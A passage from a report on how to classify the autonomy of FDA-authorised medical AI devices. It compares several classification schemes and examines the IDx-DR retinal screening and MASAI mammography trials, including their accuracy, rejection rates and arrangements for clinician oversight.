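In Magrabi's slides, the class depends on whether the user can verify the output and whether the user can rely or act on it. The coders looked for this information in the device description and the indications for use, where a single sentence could decide the class. EnsoSleep marks sleep stages and pauses in breathing on a sleep recording. Under its indications for use, every automatically scored event is subject to verification by a qualified clinician, so the coders classed it as assistive. The other device that codes features or events automatically had no such restriction, so they classed it as autonomous information, although both devices automate analysis. The quantifying devices split in the same way, with almost half classed as assistive.

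A manufacturer may include such sentences because, for example, the law reserves diagnosis to certain professions or the manufacturer wants clinicians to be responsible for errors. Lyell and colleagues therefore warn against using them to judge how trustworthy a device is. The sentences also don't guarantee that clinicians check the device's output. OsteoDetect, which looks for fractures on X-rays, is classed as assistive, yet the FDA's review lists the risk that users will rely on the absence of a finding and not examine the image properly. A clinician who does this is in effect using an assistive device as an autonomous one.

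Taken together, the stage and autonomy codings mean that at most 14 of the 29 decision devices can belong to the autonomous-decision class. For at least 15, more than half, the software proposes an answer and the indications for use leave the decision with the clinician.

Lyell and colleagues also rank the classes by autonomy, with assistive at the bottom. This places SubtleMR, which removes noise from MRI scans, above Profound AI, which marks suspected breast cancers, because a radiologist has to confirm or dismiss each of Profound AI's marks, while SubtleMR's indications don't require anyone to check its output this way. But most people would expect the opposite order, and Magrabi's slides number autonomous information 1 and assistive 2. It is safer to treat the classes as three ways of dividing work than as steps on a scale.

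### How far the two raters agreed

Lyell and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the devices:

ICC = variance between devices ÷ (variance between devices + variance between raters + remaining error)

An ICC of 1 means that both raters gave every device the same code. The ICC was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 0.98) for autonomy and 0.70 (0.53 to 0.82) for stage. About 30% of the variation in the stage codes therefore came from the raters and from error.

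The ICC treats the codes as numbers, so it penalises a disagreement between stages 1 and 4 nine times as heavily as one between stages 2 and 3. It also falls when most devices have similar codes, because disagreements are then large relative to the real variation between devices. This affects the ICC for stage, since 43 of the 49 devices ended up in two neighbouring stages. Assuming that the raters never differed by more than one step, a rough back-calculation from the final counts gives about 14 disputed devices for stage and 2 for autonomy. If the raters had also disputed 14 devices on autonomy, its ICC would still have been about 0.80, so the clustering explains only part of the gap between the two ICCs.

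The rest probably reflects what the raters had to judge. They could code autonomy by looking for a sentence about verification or responsibility, and two careful readers will usually agree on whether it is there. They had to decide what the clinical task was before they could code the stage. The 0.97 agreement does not show that clinicians use the devices as described, because both raters worked from the same documents. Lyell and colleagues say that they coded intended use and that actual use may differ.

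### Is a mark on a mammogram a decision?

Lyell and colleagues classify a mark over a suspected tumour as decision selection, because it shows that the device has decided whether cancer is present. In the 2000 model, however, highlighting falls under information acquisition.

Having a threshold doesn't settle whether a device's output is a decision or a cue. Setting a threshold involves weighing consequences, which marks a decision in the 2000 model. But someone also chose the oxygen level at which a monitor turns a reading red, and a red reading is still a cue.

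The two codings differ because they are based on different tasks. Under the 2021 rule, a device automates decision selection if it provides an outcome for the clinical task. Each mark is a proposed outcome if the task is to find lesions, but it is evidence to weigh along with the rest of the image if the radiologist's task is to decide whether a woman needs further tests. Radiologists confirm or dismiss Profound AI's marks while they interpret the scan, which fits either description.

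The 2021 coding is the more cautious one for choosing safeguards, and there is a good argument for it. An anaesthesiologist can read a low oxygen figure whether or not the monitor colours it, but a radiologist may never notice a faint tumour that the software has left unmarked, and may take the clean image as reassurance. The missing mark then has the same effect as a wrong answer, even though the raw image was on the screen. The same reasoning applies to the polyp detector.

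### Why a stroke notifier is an "autonomous decision"

The autonomous-decision class consists mainly of triage notifiers. One of them, Briefcase, checks incoming scans for urgent problems such as bleeding in the skull or a blocked large artery and alerts the radiologist, who still reads the scan. The class also includes IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

The software decides which scan should be read first without a clinician, because nobody has to approve the alert before it appears. Whether the patient has had a stroke is a separate decision, for which the alert only provides information.

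"Autonomous" can be too strong even for the order in which scans are read. This report codes the choice of the next scan at level 4 when the software alerts the radiologist but leaves the choice to them. If a hospital connects the same software so that flagged scans move to the top of the list automatically, the level is 7. The FDA documents that Lyell and colleagues coded describe the product before a hospital decides how to connect it.

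The reading order also affects patients whose scans raise no alert. In its review of another notifier, ContaCT, the FDA listed two risks: a missed case could lead to late or incorrect treatment, and a false alarm could delay other cases. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. If a false alarm moves the last scan to the front, the other 19 patients each wait ten minutes longer, and one of them may have a stroke that the software missed.

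*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023), a preprint on software for interpreting medical images, describes a triage flag as a yes or no for the whole case, with no marks on the image to show where the problem might be. The main study the FDA requires tests the software without a clinician. The agency has also written to remind health care providers that notifiers for blocked large arteries in the brain are not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage. A physician who treats an unflagged scan as clear is using the notifier for diagnosis, which the FDA did not authorise.

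### What the highest stage hides

The 2000 model gives a system four values, one for each stage, and the 2021 coding keeps only the one for the highest stage. Devices with the same code can therefore differ at any earlier stage. For example, the AI-ECG Platform reports whether common heart conditions are present and lets the clinician view the original tracing. A product that reported the same conditions without the tracing would also count as decision selection, although the clinician would have nothing to check the report against.

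The rule produces its oddest results at the top of the scale, action implementation. Lyell and colleagues illustrate this stage with an implanted defibrillator, but neither of the two devices they placed in it treats patients. Caption Guidance helps a sonographer position the ultrasound probe and automatically records the heart images once their quality is good enough. FluoroShield controls the part of an X-ray machine that shapes the beam. It keeps a live view of the region of interest and refreshes the surrounding area only once or twice a second, which reduces the radiation dose for patient and staff.

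The action both devices carry out is collecting images. In the 2000 model, moving a sensor is the simplest form of information acquisition. On that reading, both devices belong at the first stage, and no device in the sample carries out a treatment decision. Coding FluoroShield as acquisition rather than action also raises the question of what the physician might miss outside the region of interest between refreshes.

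The next table is this report's own recoding of the 49 devices. It shows how the totals change as each disputed group moves to information automation.

| Coding rule | Information automation | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Lyell and colleagues published it | 18 | 29 | 2 |
| The 6 devices that mark features count as information | 24 | 23 | 2 |
| The 10 triage notifiers do too | 34 | 13 | 2 |
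| The 2 devices that control imaging equipment do too | 36 | 13 | 0 |

The 2021 paper's definition of information acquisition includes helping with presentation by sorting data, which supports moving the triage notifiers to that stage. The published coding puts 29 of the 49 devices (59%) at the decision stage, and the most sceptical coding puts 27% there. Both follow from defensible readings of the same documents, so anyone who quotes the 29 as evidence that medical AI mostly makes decisions should also give the rule used to classify the devices.

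### Schemes that give one label

Other classifications reduce a product to one word or number, usually for billing, regulation or assigning liability.

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes CPT, the codes US physicians use to report their services. CPT's *Appendix S* (2025) sorts AI services into three classes. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data, augmentative software analyses or quantifies data, and autonomous software reaches conclusions without a physician's concurrent involvement. A physician has to interpret and report on assistive and augmentative output, but not on autonomous output.

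Feedback showed that applicants and reviewers needed a clearer line between the classes, especially between assistive and augmentative, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026, by which time it had accepted 43 codes classified in this way, for code years up to 2028. Under the new wording, in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, augmentative software derives a parameter such as a score or category. Assistive software does not, though its output may include phrases such as "suggestive of" or "risk for". An ECG program that prints a phrase about the risk of a weak heart could therefore be assistive, while one that uses the same model to print a risk score would be augmentative. Plain measurements, such as brain volume, remain hard to classify because the assistive class excludes quantities and augmentative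 output has to go beyond measuring.

The AMA's autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software makes a recommendation and a physician accepts or rejects it. At level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes. On this report's mapping, these correspond roughly to levels 4 or 5, level 6, and level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. The AMA therefore calls some software autonomous even though a physician decides on every recommendation. Lyell and colleagues would normally class such software as assistive, so a hospital needs to know which definition of "autonomous" a contract uses.

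Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed a graded scheme in 2020 because they found the usual split between assistive and autonomous too coarse. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from their Harvard programme, describes the scheme as a risk-based model meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. The scheme is modelled on the one used for self-driving cars and has five levels: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the medical domain and patient population are.

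The question about the backup covers something the 2021 coding misses. Every scan that a stroke notifier fails to flag still reaches a radiologist, but perhaps hours too late, and neither the stage nor the autonomy class records that delay. The proposal also ties levels to liability. Clinicians would be liable for errors with assistive software. At the middle level, liability would depend on whether the software caused the error directly or the clinician made it after stepping in as backup. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that "autonomy" is hard to define for algorithms that depend on so many people's contributions. The objection matters more for liability than for design, because an anaesthesiologist still needs to know whether the pump will act without her, however many people wrote its software.

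Lopes, Faria and Santos (2024) used Sheridan's ten levels directly in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*. They reviewed 43 studies of systems that predict clinical or organisational events or recommend what to do about them. They could assign a level to only 24: three at level 4, ten at level 5 and eleven at level 7. All eleven level 7 systems made predictions, while the four systems that recommended actions were all at level 5. Taken literally, this means software that forecasts an event has more autonomy than software that recommends a response.

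The result comes from applying a decision scale to information automation. A forecast appears on the screen without anyone's approval, and under the review's criteria a system can qualify for level 7 by producing structured information about a process. In the 2000 model, a system that only forecasts is at level 1 for the decision. The review's criteria are also very loose, because a system has to meet only one of three conditions for its level, and one of these, access to data for evaluating the situation, is the same for levels 2 to 10. Only 4 of the 43 studies described a system in use, so many of the levels describe an arrangement between software and staff that did not yet exist.

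The newest of these schemes, Shujaat's (2026) *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, defines levels from L0, where the dentist does everything, to L5, where a system works without real-time supervision within a narrow field. The main boundary is at L3, where software moves from advising to carrying out tasks. Shujaat assigns levels to functions rather than whole products. In an implant system, software that outlines the anatomy for the dentist to confirm is at L2, and a robotic module that guides the drilling along the approved path is at L3. Rating each function separately keeps much of the detail that is lost when a product gets a single code for its highest stage.

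Shujaat also treats risk as partly independent of autonomy. Software that plans the steps of an orthodontic aligner and software that prepares bone for surgery could have the same autonomy, but a dentist can replace an aligner and can't put bone back. But the framework doesn't consistently separate risk from autonomy. Relative risk rises with every level in its summary table, and its checklist for assigning levels includes how reversible a failure is. The framework also leaves the old dispute about marks on images unsettled, since software that detects and annotates findings on X-rays is an example of L1 and software that detects tooth decay is an example of L2. Shujaat presents the framework as a concept without empirical validation, and nobody has yet reported how well two raters would agree on its levels.

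The FDA is considering a similar separation for generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one axis would run from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, such as prescribing, and the other would measure the harm a wrong output could do. The 2000 model also considers the consequences of errors separately.

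### The list since 2020

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiology for 154. All but 61 of the listed devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. No device on the list uses generative AI.

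The 49 devices of 2021 are about 3% of that total and were an incomplete sample even then. Mesko's yearly figures add up to about 230 authorisations by the end of 2019, several times the 59 approvals that Lyell and colleagues included. Part of the difference arises because their study excluded devices that did not support a clinician's task or decision. Another part comes from the documents, since nearly a third of the included approvals did not mention machine learning. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that its list is not comprehensive and that the agency finds entries mainly through AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications.

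Later studies have classified more devices, but by other properties. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a July 2026 analysis that sorted every device listed up to the end of 2025 by regulatory pathway, review panel and manufacturer. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, notes that most surgical robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 had low levels of autonomy. These figures don't show how many of the 1,614 devices inform a decision and how many propose one.

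The closest successor to the 2021 coding is a preprint by McNamara and colleagues, who sorted 104 imaging products with FDA clearances from January 2016 to October 2023 by intended use. Triage made up 59% of them, and software that marks the location of lesions another 19%. The triage share is not comparable with that of the 2021 sample, where 10 of 49 devices did triage, because McNamara and colleagues left out general image-processing software, which can include tools for enhancing or measuring images.

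Among the 49 devices, the division of labour between clinician and software varied by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage devices, whereas the 14 for breast cancer included triage, detection, diagnosis and combinations of the last two. A radiologist may therefore encounter AI output before opening a brain scan and throughout the reading of a mammogram. The software interpreted the image without a clinician reviewing it in only one application.

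## Retinal screening without a clinician's reading

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets primary care offices do the examination. An assistant photographs the eyes, and software analyses the photographs. In 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that needs no clinician to interpret the image. The survey of 49 devices placed it in the "autonomous decision" category.

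### From the camera to the referral

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the examination. A member of the clinic's existing staff, with four hours of training, takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, software checks whether the four photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If three attempts fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and gets three more. Once the photographs pass, separate detectors look for signs of the disease, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient.

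If the result is "more than mild retinopathy detected", staff refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it is "not detected", the patient should be screened again in a year. "Insufficient quality" means there is no result about the disease, so someone has to arrange another way of examining the eyes. The cut-off matches the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guideline, which recommends yearly follow-up for people with no or mild retinopathy and a specialist's evaluation for anyone with more severe disease.

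The coding below is this report's own.

| Stage | Who does what | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The operator takes the photographs; software checks them and advises a retake or drops | Low to moderate |
| Information analysis | Software finds the signs of disease and combines them | High |
| Decision selection (is there more than mild retinopathy?) | Software issues the result without anyone's approval | Level 7 |
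| Action implementation | Staff inform the patient and arrange the referral | Manual |

The software is at level 7 if issuing the result counts as the action. If the decision is whether to send the patient to a specialist, the software is only at level 4 by the scale's wording, because it suggests one option and staff carry it out. But level 4 is meant for a person who could choose differently, and an assistant who can't read a retinal photograph has no grounds for doing so. Level 7 therefore describes her position better. It also fits a negative result, which takes effect without any further step because the patient goes home.

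### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. IDx, which made the software, funded the trial, but an outside company held the locked software so that IDx could not alter it. Certified photographers also took a more extensive set of images of each participant, which three expert readers at a Wisconsin reading centre graded by majority vote. Of the 900 participants, 819 had both an expert grade and a software result.

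| Software's result | Experts: more than mild | Experts: none or mild |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The sensitivity estimate was above the 85% target, but its interval extends below it, and the formal test required only that sensitivity exceed 75%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the participants whom the experts could grade. Nearly a quarter of participants needed pupil-dilating drops first. Of the 33 people whose photographs never passed the quality check, 10 had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic can't treat a rejected photograph as a negative result.

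The disease results went straight to a research contractor, and the clinic staff never saw them. The trial therefore measured how well the software read photographs taken by ordinary staff. It provided no evidence on whether patients would get their referrals or act on them.

### Does screening qualify for a high decision level?

Retinal screening isn't urgent, so only two of the 2000 model's grounds for high decision automation could apply: that errors do little harm, and that nobody will ever have to take over from the software. The case for automation also depends on the task being narrow enough for someone to measure the software's reliability.

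The FDA authorised the software for a narrow task, detecting one disease in adults aged 22 and over who have not already been diagnosed with it. This is a drawback because the retina can also show other diseases. In the trial, six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result, as did 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. A patient told that her screening was clear may well think her eyes are healthy.

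The system's reliability is known under the trial's conditions but is less certain elsewhere. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial's clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, cites a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. Human examiners also miss many cases, which makes them a weak benchmark. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found between 33% and 73% of the cases that the trial's expert standard identifies.

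A false alarm means a trip, some worry and perhaps a lost day's pay for the patient, but an eye specialist examines her before anyone treats her. A missed case is worse because nobody checks the patient again for a year. In the trial, though, the software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Most of the 25 people it missed had milder disease, for which a year's delay is less likely to lead to vision loss.

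The takeover condition is the doubtful one. Primary care staff did not read retinal photographs before the software was introduced, so they have no skill to lose and no monitoring to neglect. But when the software rejects a patient's photographs, someone trained to examine eyes has to take over. A clinic can probably cope when this happens with 4% of patients. If the share is much larger, the clinic needs the specialists whose scarcity was its reason for buying the software.

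### More examinations, and what follows them

The best evidence for removing the specialist's reading is that more people get examined. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral with extra education about why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, while 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group did so within six months. The AI group's rate was 100% because the camera was already at the clinic, an arrangement the AI system makes possible.

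The trial's other comparison is weaker. Of the 25 young people with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider, and Wolf and colleagues compared this with the same 22% in the referral group. But those with a positive result had just learned that they might have an eye disease, while the referral group had been told to go for a routine check. A specialist's review of the photographs found no missed cases and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The software also has no FDA clearance for this age group.

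A trial in Rwanda compared referral attendance among patients with a positive AI reading. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy, a review, reports that 51.5% of those who heard the result at once attended, against 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader (p = 0.048). *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found higher attendance after AI screening and attributes it mainly to the speed of the result. An on-site specialist could presumably achieve the same, but most clinics don't have one.

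In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) studied an eye clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had more patients than they could see. All eligible patients with diabetes had the AI examination, but a negative result ended the visit only on 51 randomly chosen days. On those days the clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on the 54 control days, an increase of 40%.

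Specialists saw 920 patients with diabetes in 819 hours on control days and 858 in 763 hours on AI days, or 1.12 an hour in both cases. The whole increase therefore came from the 331 visits that ended with the software's negative result. The specialists did see more complicated patients on AI days, but they scheduled no more retinal treatments per day. Some authors, like one from the youth trial, are affiliated with the software's maker. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most evidence on deep learning for retinal images still concerns diagnostic accuracy, and few trials have measured what happens to patients.

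### When a third of patients get no result

A hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, where an ophthalmologist visits once a week, got far fewer usable photographs than the American practices. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, examined 875 inpatients with diabetes there in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not take a full set of photographs of 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, so only 63.4% got a result.

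Hunfeld and colleagues had ruled out drops because they carry a small risk when no eye doctor is present, and retakes after a rejection because they thought a busy clinic would not have time. The American protocol allowed both. The gap between 96% and 63% therefore reflects differences in how each team used the product and in the patients, many of whom in Karlsburg already had advanced eye disease. Age also made a difference, since older people tend to have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those with rejected photographs were 61.

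The operator's skill at taking photographs, the part of the task that remained manual, also mattered. One nurse failed to get photographs of 15.8% of her patients, and another failed with 3.3%. A medical student had 46.9% of cases rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but the student's skill faded over a break of more than six months, after which 18.8% were rejected.

The software's grade matched the ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of patients with a result, was too severe in 41.0% and was too mild in 4.8%. These figures look worse than the American ones partly because the German version sorts patients into four grades. A healthy eye graded as mild therefore counts as an error, although it would not lead to a referral under the American cut-off. Each patient also had only one ophthalmologist's examination as the reference.

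Rejected photographs can overload a referral service even if the software reads the rest just as accurately. The next table gives illustrative numbers for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. It assumes that the software has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, that the clinic refers everyone whose photographs are rejected, and that the disease is as common among those patients as among the rest.

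| Share rejected | Referred after a positive result | Referred after a rejection | Total referred | Share of those referred who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 161 | 40 | 201 | 43% |
| 20% | 134 | 200 | 334 | 27% |
| 37% | 106 | 370 | 476 | 19% |

The decision level is the same in every row, but the specialist sees more than twice as many patients in the last row as in the first, and four out of five patients in the last row don't need to see her.

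Loosening the quality check would reduce rejections but could make the results less reliable. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different system on 686 eyes at an Indian community health centre. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, but the software rejected only four. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for retinopathy that needed referral and 26.5% for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A clinic that chose software only for its low rejection rate could therefore end up with a system that misses most cases of macular oedema.

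### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Rejected photographs were also the main problem when Google tried its own retinal system in Thailand, which has roughly 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. Before the clinics used the AI, nurses photographed the eyes, made a first assessment and emailed apparently normal images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The ophthalmologist typically took another week or two to reply. Most nurses could recognise an abnormal retina but not grade it, and some hoped to use the software's results to support their judgement to physicians who dismissed it.

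The software could return an answer within ten minutes, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for screening in Thailand. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses retook or edited the pictures. The images also had to be uploaded for analysis, and slow connections caused queues. One nurse described patients who had waited since six in the morning while the clinic managed ten screenings in two hours.

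Such a rule also gives nurses a reason to enrol patients selectively. Patients had to agree to take part in the study, and a nurse who expects a rejection and knows that the patient has no car might reasonably advise her to stay with the slower email route. If many nurses did this, patients with cloudy lenses and small pupils would be missing from the results, and the measured rejection rate would be too low.

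The level of decision automation does not explain these difficulties, because a clinic with good lighting, a fast connection and an eye hospital nearby could run the same software at the same level with little difficulty. The four-stage profile is somewhat more useful. It shows that a person still takes the photographs, which makes the room, the camera and the operator's training relevant. It does not show the slow connection, which delays the result between two stages, or the distance to the specialist, which determines how much of a burden a rejection places on the patient.

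The software reported only that an image was ungradable. The decision to refer the patient came from the study protocol, which required a referral without anyone checking whether the patient needed one. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team later had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This lowered the level of automation for ungradable images without changing the software.

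### Who oversees the results

When no clinician reads the images, someone else must take responsibility for a wrong reading. The manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes this liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls exceptional. The arrangement is sensible because the manufacturer has the means to catch such an error, while a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph does not. The clinic remains responsible for the rest of the screening. It must train the operators, maintain the camera, enrol only patients for whom the FDA authorised the software, and make sure that someone books each referral and notices missed appointments.

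False alarms are easier to discover than missed cases. An eye specialist examines the people with a positive result, so she will find false alarms in her normal work and can report them if the clinic gives her a way to. Nobody examines the people with a negative result, so a missed case may not surface until the next screening a year later, when it is hard to tell from disease that developed in between, or until the patient's sight fails. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes the loss of continual feedback as a drawback of taking the clinician out of the reading.

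Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise IDx-DR, especially because of its false positives. Patients with false positives are already referred to a physician. Having a physician read every negative as well would catch missed cases, but would restore most of the work the software was supposed to remove. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, patients got the software's recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists read every image as a safety mechanism. This suits a trial period, after which a programme could reduce the review in phases, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

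The cheaper alternative is sampled review, in which a specialist reads only a share of the images after the results have taken effect. Its weakness is that misses are rare, so a sample from one clinic contains too few to show whether the software has got worse. In an illustrative clinic that screens 1,000 patients a year, 100 of them with the disease, software with 87% sensitivity misses 13 people among about 830 negative results. A specialist who rereads a random tenth of the negatives should expect to find one or two of them. If sensitivity fell to 74%, there would be 26 misses and she should expect to find two or three, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Across 50 such clinics, the expected number found would rise from 65 to 130, which would make the deterioration obvious.

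Someone therefore has to pool results across clinics. The maker is well placed to do it, since it holds the images and carries the liability, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer, so a health authority or an independent reading centre would be a better choice to grade the sample. A single clinic can still learn a good deal from figures that require no specialist:

- the share of photographs rejected, for each operator and each camera
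- the share of patients with a positive result
- the share of referred patients who attend.

A sudden rise in rejections may mean a dirty lens or a new member of staff, and the clinic can find out the same week. Counting examinations is less informative. *Investigation into Application of AI and Telemedicine in Rural Communities* summarises an American rollout of LumineticsCore in which health centres tracked monthly examinations against a target. A centre could keep meeting that target while the software missed more cases than before, or while most referred patients never saw a specialist.

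## AI in breast screening: several levels in one programme

Patients get IDx-DR's results without anyone reading the photographs. In the large European studies of AI in breast screening, radiologists still look at every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether she needs more tests. The software affects how many radiologists look at the images and what they know before they start.

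### From two readers to one or two

European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination. In Sweden, a reader who finds a case difficult can refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists review it and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. But double reading finds cancer in only about five women in a thousand, so the second reader spends most of her time confirming that images are normal. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

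The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the women whose mammograms need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether it went to a second reader.

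| Score | Radiologists who read the images | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | One | None |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |
| Highest 1%, within score 10 | Two, with instructions to recall unless the finding is obviously false | Yes |

The software gave 3,800 examinations (7.2%) a score of 10, including 655 in the extra-high group. Another 368 had no score and went to ordinary double reading.

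Radiologists could see the score in their worklist and on the monitor before they read the images. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a dice before each session to decide which group's images to read.

### One program at two levels

Transpara has two functions in this procedure, and they belong at different levels. The coding is this report's own.

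| Function | The decision | What the software does | What the radiologist does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating readers | Do one or two radiologists read these images? | Settles it through the score | Sees the score | 7 |
| Marking lesions | Does this woman need more tests? | Points to suspicious areas | Decides whether to recall her | 4 |

Allocation is at level 7 because nobody approves it for the individual woman, and the radiologist learns of it from the score. People chose the threshold, but only once, for everybody. A radiologist can still bring in colleagues through a consensus meeting, but only if she sees something in the images that makes her unsure.

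Level 4 fits the marks if a mark counts as a proposed decision, which the survey of 49 devices showed to be debatable. The radiologist still has real freedom to decide. The extra-high group held the cases the software rated most suspicious, and the radiologist's instructions for it leaned towards recall. Even so, readers recalled only 38.9% of these women and sent roughly 400 home after reviewing their cases.

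If a hospital described this AI as "level 4 decision support", the description would be accurate for recalls but would omit that about 48,900 women, 92% of the AI group, had one reader instead of the ordinary programme's two. Suppose, for illustration, that these women have 100 cancers between them, that a first reader finds 75, and that a second would find 5 more. Without the second reader, those 5 cancers would be missed. An audit of how radiologists respond to the marks would not detect these misses, because they did not result from a radiologist accepting bad advice about a mark.

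The two functions can also fail together. If the software gives a faint tumour a low score of 3, only one radiologist reads the images. She has already seen the score, and there are no marks for her to turn on at the end. In ordinary double reading, a second radiologist reads the images whatever the first one thought.

The amount of human reading also depends on calibration. The maker had set Transpara to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. At a full tenth, about 1,500 more women would have had a second reader. The shortfall may have done no harm, but it shows that the software's calibration can change staffing without anyone deciding to. Google's mammography system had a similar problem when it ran at 12 screening sites without influencing care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that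 the live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A programme that allocates readers by score therefore has to monitor how many women fall into each band, especially after a new camera or a software update.

Level 7 is above the limit that the 2000 model recommends for high-risk decisions. The risk of allocation looks small for any one woman, since a wrong allocation harms her only if she has cancer, the single reader misses it and a second reader would have caught it. But the same rule applies to every woman in the programme, and only a comparison of large groups can show whether it leads to more deaths or fewer.

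### What happened to the women

Hernström and colleagues reported detection, recalls and workload. A year later, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results on interval cancers, the trial's primary outcome, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
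|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | Ratio 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

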